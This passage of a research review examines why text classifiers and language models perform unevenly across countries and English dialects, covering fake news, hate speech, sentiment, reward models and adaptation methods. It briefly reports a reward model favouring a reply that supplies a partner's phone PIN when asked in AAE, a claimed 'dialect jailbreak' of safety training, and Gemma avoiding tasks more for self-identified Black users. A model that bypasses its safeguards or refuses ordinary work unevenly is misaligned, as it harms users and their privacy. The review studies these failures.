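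Even this drop has other possible causes. Four of the five American outlets are broadcasters, while four of the five British ones are newspapers. The only unreliable outlets with a known location, Infowars and True Pundit, are American, so a classifier trained on British news could have partly learned to tell British writing from American.

Whether British or American news was the better training material depended on which set of numbers the classifiers used. British-trained classifiers always did better abroad with the 194 measurements, by 78.4% to 48.8% in one case, while American-trained ones always did better with the 100 learned numbers. Training on both countries' reliable news together did not solve the problem, because the classifiers then mistook more unreliable articles for reliable ones.

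### How publishers' habits inflate scores

ISOT is a widely used English collection of real and fake news. Its 21,417 real articles all came from the news agency Reuters, and its 23,481 fake ones came from other websites that fact-checkers had flagged. Classifiers routinely score above 98% on it. Verma (2026), in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, investigated what these classifiers had learned.

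A program given only each article's subject label classified every article correctly, because the real and fake articles shared no subject labels. The name "Reuters" appeared in 99.2% of the real articles and 0.04% of the fake ones. About 19% of the test articles also appeared word for word in the training data.

Verma removed the subject labels, the agency's name and the duplicates, but the F1 score of a simple word-based classifier fell only from 99.4% to 98.1%. Deleting the 1,000 most informative words still left an F1 score of about 93%, as did using only the headlines. The classifier relied on publishing habits found throughout the text. Words such as "said" and the names of weekdays counted towards "real", while "video" and "featured image" counted towards "fake".

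To see whether any of this helped with judging truth, Verma tested three ISOT-trained classifiers on 1,267 short political statements from the LIAR dataset, all checked by the American fact-checking organisation PolitiFact. The measure was ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen false statement gets a higher "fake" score than a randomly chosen true one. The classifiers scored between 0.54 and 0.57, where guessing gives 0.5, and all three were less accurate than always answering "real" would have been.

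Both collections are in English and deal largely with American politics, so a change of country cannot explain this failure. Text length may explain some of it. LIAR's statements average 18 words, compared with about 415 for ISOT's articles, so they contain few cues for a classifier of publishing style.

In a test within ISOT that kept text length similar, Verma trained classifiers on Reuters' political news and some sections of the fake news, then tested them on Reuters' world news and the remaining fake sections. Average precision fell from almost 100% to 94.8% for a word-based classifier and to 87.1% for DistilBERT, a small pretrained language model.

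DistilBERT labeled nearly every article fake, but only 15% of those articles were fake. Yet its F1 score was above 99.9% on held-out articles from the sections it was trained on, so its developers would have had no warning of this problem.

### When transfer fails without a change of country

*When Benchmarks Mislead* (Haroon, 2026) repeated this kind of test in two languages. Haroon fine-tuned XLM-RoBERTa, a language model pretrained on about 100 languages, on one collection and tested it on another in the same language. The last column of the table shows how well the same model did on the test collection after training on part of it.

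| Task | Training collection | Test collection | Accuracy | Accuracy after training on the test collection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urdu fake news | Ax-to-Grind | Notri-Fact | 50.1% | 95.3% |
| Urdu fake news | Notri-Fact | Ax-to-Grind | 77.3% | 92.9% |
| English fake news | WELFake | ISOT | 50.0% | 100% |
| English fake news | ISOT | WELFake | 50.1% | 98.8% |
| English sarcasm | Forum posts | Tweets | 64.0% | 68.5% |

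Haroon also reports F1 scores as low as 0.005 and describes them as averages over both categories. These scores look like errors, because giving every article in a balanced collection the same label would produce an average of about 0.33, so the accuracy figures are safer to rely on. The table omits the reverse sarcasm test, from tweets to forum posts, because Haroon describes it both as a collapse and as unfinished due to a technical error.

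In Ax-to-Grind, fake articles average 117 words and real ones 35. In Notri-Fact, both kinds average 160 to 170 words. The classifier trained on Ax-to-Grind labeled 99.7% of Notri-Fact's articles fake, and Haroon concludes that it had learned to treat long articles as fake.

This explanation is plausible but unproven. When Haroon cut every Ax-to-Grind article to 50 words, the classifier did almost as well within that collection, so it had other clues. Even after the cut, many fake articles would still have been longer than the real ones. Testing the shortened version on Notri-Fact would have been more informative, but Haroon does not report doing so.

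The English failures are harder to explain. Haroon attributes them partly to ISOT's reliance on Reuters, but Reuters is also one of WELFake's four sources. A classifier trained on WELFake had therefore probably seen Reuters articles labelled as real, yet it did no better than chance on ISOT.

Sarcasm detection transferred much better. The classifier trained on forum posts was only 4.5 percentage points less accurate on tweets than one trained on tweets. Neither was very accurate, so accuracy also had less room to fall.

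A classifier's failure to transfer between two countries is weak evidence that their populations differ. Suppose its accuracy falls from 95% on its original dataset to 60% on one from another country, but also falls to 65% on a different dataset from its own country. The change of country can then explain only about five of the 35 points lost.

In Horne and colleagues' results for news, this extra loss is about one point on average but about 25 points for support vector machines. With only five outlets in each group, the study is too small to show which figure is more accurate. A better study would use dozens of outlets from each country, including unreliable ones, and test each classifier on new outlets from both the country it was trained on and the other country.

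### One day of tweets from twelve samples

*HateDay* avoids some of these problems because all its texts came from one platform on one day. Tonneau and colleagues drew 240,000 tweets at random, 20,000 in each of eight languages and 20,000 from each of four countries where English is the main language on Twitter.

Three annotators labelled each sample using the same rulebook. They first practised on sets of 100 posts until their agreement reached 0.7 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and all three then agreed on 93.4% of the tweets. Because they shared these rules, the scores reflect differences in what people post far more than differences in what counts as hateful.

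Mean average precision across all classifiers, languages and countries was 9.4%, compared with 40% on academic datasets and 87.2% on HateCheck's test cases. With only the best classifier for each language included, the mean was 23.1% for the five European languages and 9.3% for Arabic, Indonesian and Turkish.

English did not share this European advantage. Its best score was 10.1%, about the same as Arabic (10.2%) and Indonesian (11.1%), while French reached 37.7% and Spanish 34.1%. Yet the combined academic datasets contain 590,142 labelled posts in English and only 18,071 in French.

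Americans wrote much of the text in English hate speech datasets, yet the best score on American tweets was 12.3%, far below those for India (42.9%) and Nigeria (30.9%). Kenya had the lowest, at 9.1%.

Much of this pattern could come from prevalence. The formula for precision can be rearranged as:

precision ÷ (1 − precision) = [prevalence ÷ (1 − prevalence)] × (recall ÷ false positive rate)

If a classifier's recall and false positive rate stay the same, the left-hand side is proportional to the term in square brackets, which is about 3.4 times as large for India as for the United States. If we treat average precision as ordinary precision, the American score of 12.3% gives 0.123 ÷ 0.877 = 0.14 on the left. Multiplying by 3.4 gives 0.48, which corresponds to a precision of 33%. The table applies this rough correction to Perspective API. Apart from the general language models, it is the only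 classifier the team tested in all four countries.

| Country | Prevalence of hate | Perspective API's score | Estimated score at India's prevalence | Best score by any classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 1.7% | 42.9% | 43% | 42.9% |
| Nigeria | 0.3% | 8.6% | 35% | 30.9% |
| United States | 0.5% | 12.3% | 33% | 12.3% |
| Kenya | 0.2% | 9.1% | 46% | 9.1% |

On this estimate, prevalence accounts for about two thirds of the gap between India and the United States, and Perspective API no longer appears to perform badly on Kenyan tweets. The corrected ranking is very uncertain because the Kenyan sample contained only 31 hateful tweets and the margins of error on the original Kenyan and Nigerian scores are over six points each. Still, there is no sign that Perspective API works best on American tweets.

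The kind of hate people post may explain some of the remaining gap. In ten of the twelve samples, the best classifier missed religious hatred less often than hateful tweets overall, and political hatred more often. Religious hatred is common in India and political hatred in the United States, so Indian hate speech may be easier to detect.

Tonneau and colleagues suggest that this is due to the focus of academic research. Across the twelve samples, scores were higher where the targets of hate in academic datasets more closely resembled those in real tweets (correlation 0.76). Scores were not significantly related to the number of labelled posts.

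The focus of academic datasets is unlikely to have directly affected the best scores in ten of the twelve samples, because those scores came from Perspective API, which was developed outside academia. Some kinds of hatred may instead be easier both for researchers to collect and for classifiers to recognise.

Nigeria's high score is easier to explain because it came from a classifier that Tonneau and colleagues had earlier trained on Nigerian tweets for *NAIJAHATE*. Perspective API scored only 8.6% on the same tweets, so the prevalence of hate speech cannot explain the gap between the two classifiers.

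Local training data probably helped the Nigerian classifier a good deal. The classifier also had an advantage because *HateDay* based its rulebook partly on the definition and instructions used to label the classifier's training data. The reported 1.3-point margin of error also looks too small for a sample with about 60 hateful tweets.

Classifiers built for a country do not always do better there. The best of five classifiers made for Indian languages or for English in India scored 7.8% on the Indian tweets, far below Perspective API. All five were designed to detect abuse in general, while the rulebook defines hate more narrowly, and this mismatch could explain much of the low score.

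Offensive tweets that were not hateful caused many of the errors in every sample. They made up 32.3% of the 50 highest-scoring tweets on average, and in the American and Kenyan samples they outnumbered hateful tweets at the very top of the ranking. Other false positives quoted hate speech to discuss it, such as a tweet asking who had called Ukrainians "subhumans".

Even with the best classifier for each sample, moderators would have to review at least 10% of all tweets to find more than 80% of the hateful ones. That comes to about 19,300 tweets a day for Kenya and 5.1 million for English.

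### Sentiment and sarcasm in three Englishes

BESSTIE compares Australian, British and Indian English on two tasks, classifying texts as positive or negative and detecting sarcasm. Srirag and colleagues collected Google reviews of places in each country, leaving out tourist attractions so that most reviewers would be residents. They kept only two- and four-star reviews, which are harder to classify than one- or five-star reviews. They also collected comments from local Reddit forums, such as "melbourne" and "IndiaSpeaks". One native speaker of each variety labelled its texts.

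The team fine-tuned nine language models on each variety and tested them on the same variety. The table shows average F1 scores as percentages. It has no sarcasm scores for the reviews because almost none of them were sarcastic.

| Task | Australian | British | Indian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, reviews | 94 | 86 | 64 |
| Sentiment, Reddit | 78 | 78 | 69 |
| Sarcasm, Reddit | 62 | 58 | 56 |

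The models did worst on Indian English even after fine-tuning on it, so a lack of Indian examples in fine-tuning cannot fully explain the result. The Indian Reddit comments were about half as long as the Australian ones, which gave the models less information, and some mixed English with another language.

Srirag and colleagues looked for dialect features in texts that Mistral, the model with the best sentiment scores, had misclassified. They found 97 features in 90 Indian texts, nine in 70 Australian texts and seven in 53 British texts. They did not count features in the texts that Mistral classified correctly, which may have contained just as many, so the counts don't show that dialect caused the errors.

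An earlier pilot, *Experiences from Creating a Benchmark for Sentiment Classification for Varieties of English* (Srirag, Painter and colleagues, 2024), also gives reason to doubt that dialect is the main difficulty. It used reviewers' star ratings as labels and added reviews from New York. The table shows average F1 scores for three models, each trained and tested on reviews from the same place.

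| Reviews | New York | Australia | United Kingdom | India |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One or five stars | 93.5 | 97.2 | 96.9 | 95.0 |
| Two or four stars | 86.5 | 81.8 | 84.2 | 75.6 |

The models did slightly better on Indian reviews than on American ones when reviewers had strong opinions, and worse only when the ratings were moderate. If Indian vocabulary and grammar were the main obstacle, the models should have done worse on both. People in different countries may use two and four stars differently. Negative reviews were also rarer in India, making up about 15% of the moderate reviews there compared with 32% in New York. Rare categories are usually harder for models to learn, and the F1 score used here weights both categories equally.

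For BESSTIE, Srirag and colleagues also trained Mistral on one variety of English and tested it on the others, and sentiment scores stayed fairly stable. That fits a separate check in which an Indian and a British annotator tried to identify where 300 texts came from. They agreed only weakly (0.26 on a scale where 0 is chance) and had particular trouble telling Australian from British English. Many of the texts evidently had few features specific to one country.

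Sarcasm scores changed much more. Fine-tuning Mistral on one variety substantially improved its results on that variety but made them notably worse on the others. Srirag and colleagues attribute this to sarcasm requiring knowledge of local culture and language. Their explanation is plausible, and the comparison is better controlled than the news studies because the team collected all the comments from Reddit in the same way.

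The labels may also have contributed. A second annotator checked 50 texts from each country and agreed with the original labels less on sarcasm (0.47 to 0.63) than on sentiment (0.61 to 0.79). The original annotators had marked 42% of the Australian comments as sarcastic, compared with 22% of the British and 13% of the Indian ones. A model trained on the Australian comments could therefore label too many sincere Indian comments as sarcastic, even if their humour was no harder to classify. Adjusting the model's threshold to suit the Indian comments would show how much of the loss came from this difference in prevalence and how much from unfamiliar humour.

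## Whether large language models close the gap

A newspaper in Lagos could use a large language model (LLM) to start moderating its readers' comments without paying anyone to label examples. In the prompt, its editors could say that the comments come from Nigeria, explain what "I'm coming" means there, and list what the newspaper's rules forbid. The LLM's pretraining data almost certainly included a good deal of Nigerian writing, whereas the training data for a classifier built only on American tweets may not contain the word "dey".

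Some evidence supports this argument. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, found that larger language models predict African American English (AAE) better than smaller ones do. Dorn, Chance and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger*, tested how well seven systems recognise emotions in tweets from Los Angeles. GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model from 2024, had an average F1 score of 0.59, compared with 0.46 and 0.45 for two popular emotion classifiers. Its precision and recall were also about the same for tweets with many AAE features as for the whole sample. But two smaller LLMs scored only 0.20 and 0.15, so not every LLM is an improvement.

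The argument against LLMs closing the gap is that the same skews affect them. Filters remove AAE from pretraining data, developers rarely publish who gave feedback on a model's answers, and a company's staff write the rules on what counts as harmful. Instructions can help only with problems their writer has thought of. In Lee and colleagues' study, GPT-4 did no better when told to judge posts as people in Singapore would. In *HateDay*, Perspective API, which is not a general LLM, had the best score on ten of the twelve samples.

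### Five moderation systems in eleven languages

In October 2026, *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston) tested how well five freely available systems distinguish hateful posts from harmless ones that look similar. It used HateCheck and its counterparts in ten other languages, whose cases native speakers wrote or checked. The hateful cases contained no slurs, swearing or explicit insults. The harmless ones included friendly swearing, mentions of minority groups, and posts that quote hate speech to condemn it.

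Three of the five systems were guard models, which are LLMs trained to check what people ask chatbots. Two were versions of Qwen3Guard, with 0.6 billion and 8 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and the third was PolyGuard, with 7 billion. The other two systems were a list of offensive words and an older kind of toxicity classifier.

The table shows the probability that a guard model scores a random hateful case higher than a random harmless one, where 0.5 is chance. The last column shows how individual native speakers did on the same cases. They gave only yes-or-no answers, so their figure is the average of the share of hateful cases and the share of harmless cases they got right.

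| Language | Qwen3Guard, 0.6 billion | Qwen3Guard, 8 billion | PolyGuard | Native speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.99 |
| Spanish | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.93 |
| German | 0.59 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.91 |
| French | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| Arabic | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.86 |
| Romanised Hindi | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.92 |

In 51 of the 55 combinations of five systems and eleven languages, the system did clearly worse than native speakers. Three of the four exceptions were the guard models in French. These are weak evidence in the models' favour, because the French annotators had labelled 55% of the harmless cases hateful, which made the human standard unusually low.

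The average score across nine of the languages rose from 0.65 for the smallest guard model to 0.81 for both larger ones. Scores for the other two, Arabic and romanised Hindi (Hindi in the Latin alphabet, as many people write it online), stayed near chance, so the gap between the best and worst languages grew from about 0.2 to about 0.3. Switching to a larger model would therefore help a Spanish forum but do little for an Arabic one.

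The older toxicity classifier scored 0.64 on romanised Hindi, higher than any guard model, so the task is not impossible for software. Including a language in training is not enough to ensure good results, since PolyGuard's developers had included both Arabic and Hindi.

The results also show that false positives can be misleading on their own. The next table gives both false positives and false negatives for the larger Qwen3Guard model.

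| Language | Harmless cases flagged | Hateful cases missed |
|---|---|---|
| English | 26.2% | 8.6% |
| Spanish | 30.5% | 9.3% |
| Arabic | 28.7% | 63.4% |
| Romanised Hindi | 19.9% | 77.1% |

The model flags only 22.9% of the hateful Hindi cases, hardly more than the 19.9% it flags of the harmless ones, so it does little better than flagging a fifth of the posts at random. Because it flags fewer harmless posts in Hindi than in any other language, an audit that measured only false positives would wrongly conclude that it treats Hindi speakers best. In Arabic, PolyGuard flagged more harmless cases than in any other language (69.0%) and also missed 15.9% of the hateful ones, compared with at most 5.7% in the nine better-served languages.

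These guard models check chatbot requests against a broad safety policy, so the team tested them outside their intended task. The models are also small, and a much larger general LLM could do better. The hateful cases in each language came from only about 20 sentence templates, so the exact differences between languages are uncertain. However, chance is very unlikely to explain gaps as large as those for Arabic and Hindi.

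All three authors have ties to Tuteliq, which develops systems for detecting harmful behaviour online. Sabadin and Harding are founders and Kingston is an adviser. They therefore have an interest in showing that existing systems rely too heavily on vocabulary. However, they did not test any Tuteliq product, and they released their code and the systems' outputs, so others can check the figures.

### Anger, sarcasm and context

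GPT-4o-mini achieved similar overall scores on AAE and other tweets, but its error rates on the two groups differed greatly for some emotions. Dorn and colleagues had African American speakers of AAE label the 406 tweets with the most AAE features. By these labels, GPT-4o-mini wrongly detected anger 2.8 times as often in AAE tweets as in the others, and failed to detect joy four times as often. Adding three labelled examples to the instructions, with or without explanations, barely changed its F1 score.

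Only three people labelled the AAE tweets, and a single person labelled about a quarter of them. These three generally saw more anger than the other annotators, which should have reduced false positives. The choice of annotators therefore probably did not create the gap. Swearing may have contributed, because the team's measure of AAE counts certain swear words and a racial slur as features of the dialect.

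*Wazobia Eval* (Okoye, 2026) sorts more than 550 Nigerian Pidgin expressions into 16 categories, including "hustle fatigue" (exhaustion from a long economic struggle) and "forming" (pretending not to care). In a pilot published in August 2026, GPT-5.5 was tested on one example from each category and classified 7 of the 16 correctly.

The model did much better than guessing, which would get about one example right. But with so few examples, its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 23% to 67%. Okoye has not yet measured how often a second annotator would agree with the labels. Without a comparable test in standard English, the result also cannot show whether GPT-5.5 does worse in Pidgin.

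The model also had to judge each expression without context. No reader could tell from the words alone whether "You don try well well" is praise for a new graduate or sarcasm aimed at a mechanic who has damaged the speaker's car.

*The Register Gap* (Achi, 2026) included the same expression in a test that did describe the situation. The test had 30 invented examples of Nigerian speech, in standard English, Nigerian English, Pidgin and mixtures of these. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model from 2025, identified what the speaker meant in 26 of the 30, choosing from 14 possible intentions and a "not enough context" option. This gives some support to the idea that an LLM can use context, but Achi's descriptions contained more useful detail than a moderator would usually have.

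Achi then added written guidance, including definitions of the four kinds of speech. Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy at telling them apart rose from 33% to 73%, but it got no better at identifying what speakers meant. Its combined score for risk, emotion and several other judgements rose from 73.2 to 78.6 out of 100, while GPT-5 stayed at about 68 and Gemini 2.5 Pro at about 65. Guidance that helps one model may therefore not help another. Achi wrote the examples, assigned the correct answers and designed the scheme for a commercial media-monitoring platform, so an independent test with real posts would be much more convincing.

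### LLMs as annotators

Some teams use an LLM to label training data, then train a smaller and cheaper classifier on those labels. Okpala and Cheng (2025), in *Large Language Model Annotation Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, had GPT-4 and Llama-3 label seven hate speech datasets and trained classifiers on the labels. The classifiers flagged AAE tweets more often than tweets in Standard American English (SAE) and also had a higher false positive rate for AAE.

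Telling the LLMs which dialect a tweet was in made them flag AAE tweets even more often. When Sap and colleagues gave human annotators the same information, the annotators flagged AAE tweets less often. But their instructions also described certain words as harmless in AAE, which may explain some of the difference.

Majority voting is also less likely to correct an LLM's mistakes, because five answers from one LLM tend to repeat the same mistake, while five people's careless mistakes are usually unrelated. If the LLM consistently misreads a friendly use of a slur, all five labels will be wrong, and the classifier trained on them will learn the error. Human annotators can share a misunderstanding too, so LLM labels could still be an improvement. To find out, a team would need to train one classifier on human labels and another on LLM labels for the same tweets, then test both against labels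 from AAE speakers.

### What reward models prefer

Developers also train many LLMs with human feedback. People compare two answers to the same prompt, and a separate reward model learns to predict which one they prefer. Developers then train the LLM to give answers the reward model scores highly. If the reward model works less well for African American English, this training could pass the weakness on to the LLM.

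Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, tested 17 reward models on 1,843 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer. They converted the prompts and answers into AAE using rules that changed grammar and spelling. All 17 models then picked the better answer less often, by four percentage points on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12. One model preferred the refusal for a prompt requesting a partner's iPhone PIN in SAE, but preferred the answer that supplied a number when the prompt was "What my partner iPhone PIN?"

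The team also tested whether the models scored the same answer lower in AAE. They measured the difference with Cohen's *d*, which for paired texts is:

*d* = average difference between the two scores ÷ standard deviation of those differences

On the converted answers, every model favored SAE, with effect sizes from 0.44 to 1.03 (by convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large). But on 2,365 pairs of AAE texts and human translations, six models significantly favored SAE, nine significantly favored AAE, and two favored neither significantly.

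The evidence that reward models generally score AAE lower is weak. In an earlier check, linguistics students who speak AAE rated text produced by the spelling rules only 3.01 out of 5 for naturalness, so awkward writing rather than the dialect may have lowered the models' scores. The human-written pairs are more natural, but most are tweets and had to be scored without a prompt, whereas reward models normally score responses to prompts.

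When a prompt was in African American English (AAE), all 17 reward models gave higher scores to replies in Standard American English (SAE). Some users may also prefer SAE replies. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which AAE speakers rated a chatbot that used AAE less favourably, and trusted it less, than one that used SAE. Mire and colleagues did not use the reward models to train an LLM, so the effect on an LLM's ability to classify AAE is unknown.

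### Judging the writer instead of the text

A classifier labels a text, for example as breaking a platform's rules, and people can check the label against those rules. Some companies also use language models to assess people, for example when screening job applicants. A tweet's dialect is not evidence of its author's intelligence or honesty, so a model that infers such traits from dialect is making an error. No hate speech test would detect this error, because the model could correctly classify two tweets as harmless and still rate one author as less intelligent.

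Hofmann and colleagues studied such judgements in 12 versions of five models, the newest being GPT-4 from 2023. They adapted the matched-guise method from linguistics, in which people hear the same message in two dialects and describe each speaker. The researchers put texts such as "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream" or the SAE equivalent into prompts like "a person who says this tends to be", then compared the probabilities of various adjectives as the next word.

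The adjectives that the models linked most closely to AAE were more negative than those Americans chose to describe African Americans in any study since 1933. In invented trials where the only evidence was a text by the defendant, the models chose conviction 68.7% of the time for AAE and 62.1% for SAE. For defendants guilty of murder, they chose the death penalty 27.7% of the time for AAE and 22.8% for SAE. No real court decides cases this way, so these figures are evidence of prejudice but don't estimate harm. Texts in Appalachian English and texts with random errors did not produce the same pattern, so a general bias against nonstandard writing cannot fully explain it.

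Larger models predicted AAE better but had stronger negative associations with its speakers. This is a problem for the argument that more capable models will close the gap, because a model can get better at processing a dialect without becoming fairer to its speakers. Human feedback hardly changed these associations. On a scale from −2 to 2, the adjectives linked to AAE scored −1.15 in GPT-3 and −1.03 in GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had trained with such feedback. The adjectives linked to African Americans when the prompt named them improved more, from 0.22 to 1.05. By contrast, *Aligning to What?* (2025) reports negative associations in every model even when the prompt named the group.

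Two studies from June 2026 extend this work to newer models. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) asked three models from 2024 (Llama-3.1-8B, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o-mini) to rate 2,019 AAE tweets and their SAE translations on 12 traits, using a five-point scale. When rating each tweet separately, all three models scored the SAE versions as more articulate, with effects between 0.59 and 0.69. The effects for determination were below 0.2.

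Showing the models both versions together generally widened the gaps. DeepSeek-V3's effects grew by 52% on average, which suggests that a system for ranking applicants could be more biased than one that scores them individually. Naming the dialects widened the gaps further for DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o-mini. But in some other versions of Llama, the side-by-side comparison did not consistently increase the bias.

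A modest difference in ratings can produce an effect of 0.6, for example if SAE versions scored 0.3 points higher on average and the differences had a standard deviation of 0.5 points. The ratings were also of the tweets rather than their authors, and crowd workers had written the SAE versions, which may have been more formal or contained less swearing. A reader could reasonably call such a version more polite, but the higher scores for intelligence are harder to justify.

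The team then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B to give both versions of a tweet the same scores. This reduced the gap for some traits, including incoherence and laziness when the model rated tweets separately, but increased it for others, including rudeness and aggression.

*Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) studied how models answer people rather than how models rate them. Two models from 2025, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-3-VL-8B, were asked to complete sentences from Wikipedia about gender, race, religion and politics. Some prompts stated the user's identity ("I'm Black Male and a Sales Executive"), while others used AAE or Singlish without stating an identity.

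Qwen never refused. Gemma was 7.5 percentage points more likely to refuse a user who said he was Black than one who said he was White, but the difference fell to 0.6 points when the prompt used AAE instead of stating the user's identity. Haq and Saldías call this a "dialect jailbreak", meaning that dialect bypasses the model's safety training. They also found that answers to prompts in dialect were slightly more negative about the people they described than answers for the White profiles, by 0.006 for AAE and 0.016 for Singlish on a measure based on a probability between 0 and 1.

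"Jailbreak" is too strong a term for these results, because only 38 of the 1,743 answers counted as refusals were on policy grounds. In nearly all the others, Gemma avoided the task in another way, such as by asking for the full prompt. Out of about 2,200 prompts of each type, it did this 630 times when users said they were Black, 116 times for the AAE prompt, and 95 times for an SAE prompt that stated no identity. Leaving out the statement of identity therefore explains the drop in refusals better than using AAE does.

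## Adapting and testing a classifier before use on a new population

The editors of the Lagos newspaper could start with an LLM or a smaller classifier. Either way, they would want to adapt it to Nigerian comments and then measure how well it works on them. The table lists the main ways to adapt a classifier and the kind of shift each can correct for.

| Method | What it requires | Shift it can repair |
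|---|---|---|
| Continued pretraining | A large amount of unlabelled local text | Unfamiliar words and phrases |
| Fine-tuning on local labels | Local posts and people who can judge them | Unfamiliar text and different judgements |
| Dialect augmentation | Existing labelled posts and a list of the dialect's grammatical features | Unfamiliar grammar |
| Local threshold | An estimate of local prevalence, or a sample of labelled local posts | Different prevalence |

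### Continued pretraining on local text

In continued pretraining, developers further train a pretrained language model on unlabelled text from the target population. The training task is to predict missing words, which requires no labels, so the model can learn how people use "dey" from Nigerian posts alone. The developers then fine-tune the model as usual.

*Don't Stop Pretraining* (Gururangan, Marasović and colleagues, 2020) tested further pretraining on unlabeled text from the target domain. It used RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, and covered biomedical papers, computer science papers, news and Amazon reviews. The largest gain was in classifying why one computer science paper cites another, a task with only 1,688 training examples, where the F1 score rose from 63.0 to 75.4. The score for sorting news by topic stayed at 93.9, probably because RoBERTa had already been trained on a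 great deal of news.

The extra text has to be relevant. RoBERTa did worse than the original model on five of the eight tasks when it was further trained on text from an unrelated field. Training it only on a task's own unlabelled examples took much less computation than training it on billions of words from the wider field, and worked better on five tasks. The newspaper might therefore gain more from its own archive of comments than from a large collection of Nigerian web pages.

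These experiments changed the subject and genre of the text, whereas Painter, Srirag and colleagues (2026) changed the variety of English in *DiaLLM*. They trained three LLMs on about 20 million words of speech and writing from 18 varieties, including Indian, Nigerian and Jamaican English, and tested the models on the British, Indian and Australian texts in BESSTIE.

| Model | Sentiment, before | Sentiment, after | Sarcasm, before | Sarcasm, after |
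|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 86.1 | 89.9 | 37.5 | 42.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.1 | 87.3 | 38.3 | 34.9 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 85.2 | 82.2 | 34.4 | 12.5 |

Only Qwen clearly improved on both tasks. All three models scored 6 to 12 points lower on a set of general language tests, and 4 to 11 points lower on a version of those tests in African American English (AAE). Later training the models to follow instructions recovered some of the losses. The collection contains only about a million words per variety, which may be too little to teach a model much about any of them.

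### Labels from local readers

A classifier cannot learn from unlabelled text that people in two countries judge the same post differently, which is why the λ in Ben-David and colleagues' limit on error depends on labels from both countries. Fine-tuning on local labels addresses this, and may not require many. Fine-tuning on 574 examples was enough to double a score on cancer headlines.

Hateful posts to label are hard to find. For *NAIJAHATE*, 2,400 random tweets would have included only about four hateful ones, so Tonneau and colleagues used active learning, in which the classifier helps choose what people label next. They began with 1,607 tweets found using 89 insults and other hate-related words, plus the names of 12 communities. After fine-tuning a classifier on these, they ran it on 100 million tweets, labelled 100 from the top-scoring tenth, and added them to the training data. They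 repeated this cycle 25 times. About a quarter of the resulting 2,405 tweets, or roughly 600, were hateful.

Active learning also found a greater variety of hate. In its sample, 72.5% of the hateful tweets contained none of the listed words, compared with 7.5% in the keyword sample. Models trained on the active-learning tweets consistently performed better than models trained on the same number of keyword tweets with the same share of hateful ones. The method still depends on the classifier giving hateful posts fairly high scores, so annotators will rarely see examples of any kind of hatred that it scores low.

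Fine-tuning on local labels can also make a classifier worse at some tasks. *SEAHateCheck* (2026), which presents a set of tests for Southeast Asian languages, found that fine-tuning narrowed several gaps but made models worse at recognising some kinds of implicit hate in Indonesian, with further losses in Thai, Malay and Mandarin. It recommends balancing hateful and harmless examples in each language and mixing in older training data to preserve the model's earlier abilities.

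Developers could avoid labelling local posts by using data from elsewhere, but *When Does Hate Transfer?* (2026), a study of 14 languages, reports that performance is still uneven across languages. They could also generate examples, as researchers did for *PersonaHate* (2026) by prompting language models to write as 200 invented people about six new topics, including vaccines and the war in Ukraine. Fine-tuning on 540 of these posts improved all three models they adapted. Generated posts can help train a classifier on a new topic quickly, but they are poor evidence of how people in Lagos write about it or what they consider hateful.

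### Dialect rules and adapters

Dialect augmentation rewrites existing training examples in another dialect and keeps their labels. In *Multi-VALUE*, Ziems, Held and colleagues (2022) wrote 189 rules for the grammar of 50 varieties of English, based on a linguistic atlas. Their program applies features that the atlas lists as obligatory in a dialect wherever possible, rare features 30% of the time, and those in between 60% of the time. Native speakers of ten dialects checked 92 of the rules and judged each to be right in at least 81% of cases.

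The team tested the method on answering questions about a short text. The table shows RoBERTa's F1 scores after training on questions in Standard American English (SAE), in the test dialect, or in a mixture of features from all the dialects.

| Test questions | Trained on SAE | Trained on the test dialect | Trained on the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | 81.8 | 81.8 | 80.6 |
| Indian English | 76.1 | 80.3 | 79.7 |
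| Singaporean English | 68.8 | 80.2 | 78.5 |
| AAE | 76.6 | 81.1 | 80.0 |

The same rules produced both the training and the test questions, which makes the method look better than it would on real speech. When Indian speakers corrected the Indian English questions, training on that dialect still raised the score, but by less (from 77.7 to 80.5). Training on a mix of dialects slightly lowered the score on Standard American English.

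This method would do little for the Lagos newspaper. Its rules cover grammar but not vocabulary, so rewriting American hate speech in Nigerian grammar would leave its American slurs and targets in place. Ziems and colleagues also excluded creoles, which rules out Nigerian Pidgin. And because the method keeps the original labels, it cannot correct for cases where Nigerian readers would judge a text differently from the original annotators.

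An adapter is a small set of extra parameters that developers train while leaving the rest of the model unchanged. In low-rank adaptation, they replace a matrix of parameters *W* with *W* + *BA*, where *B* and *A* are much smaller matrices. A 768-by-768 *W* holds 589,824 numbers. If *B* has 8 columns and *A* has 8 rows, together they hold 12,288, or about 2% as many.

Painter and colleagues name three dialect adapters, TADA (2023), HyperLoRA (2023) and LoRDD (2025). TADA trains a model to represent a sentence the same way in SAE and in another dialect, and HyperLoRA generates an adapter from a description of a dialect's grammar. Like augmentation, both rely on the assumption that the sentence should get the same label in either dialect.

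Adapters also reduce the computing power needed for ordinary fine-tuning. *Efficient Hate Speech Detection* (2025) reports an average F1 score of 0.85 on a collection of 530,000 posts, mostly in Western English, after training 1.87 million parameters on a single graphics processor. For most organisations, labelling will cost far more than computing.

### Local thresholds

Under label shift, the same score should count for less in the population where hateful posts are rarer. Odds are a probability divided by one minus that probability. If a classifier's scores are accurate probabilities in the source population, developers can correct them for the target population like this:

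target odds = source odds × (odds of hate in the target ÷ odds of hate in the source)

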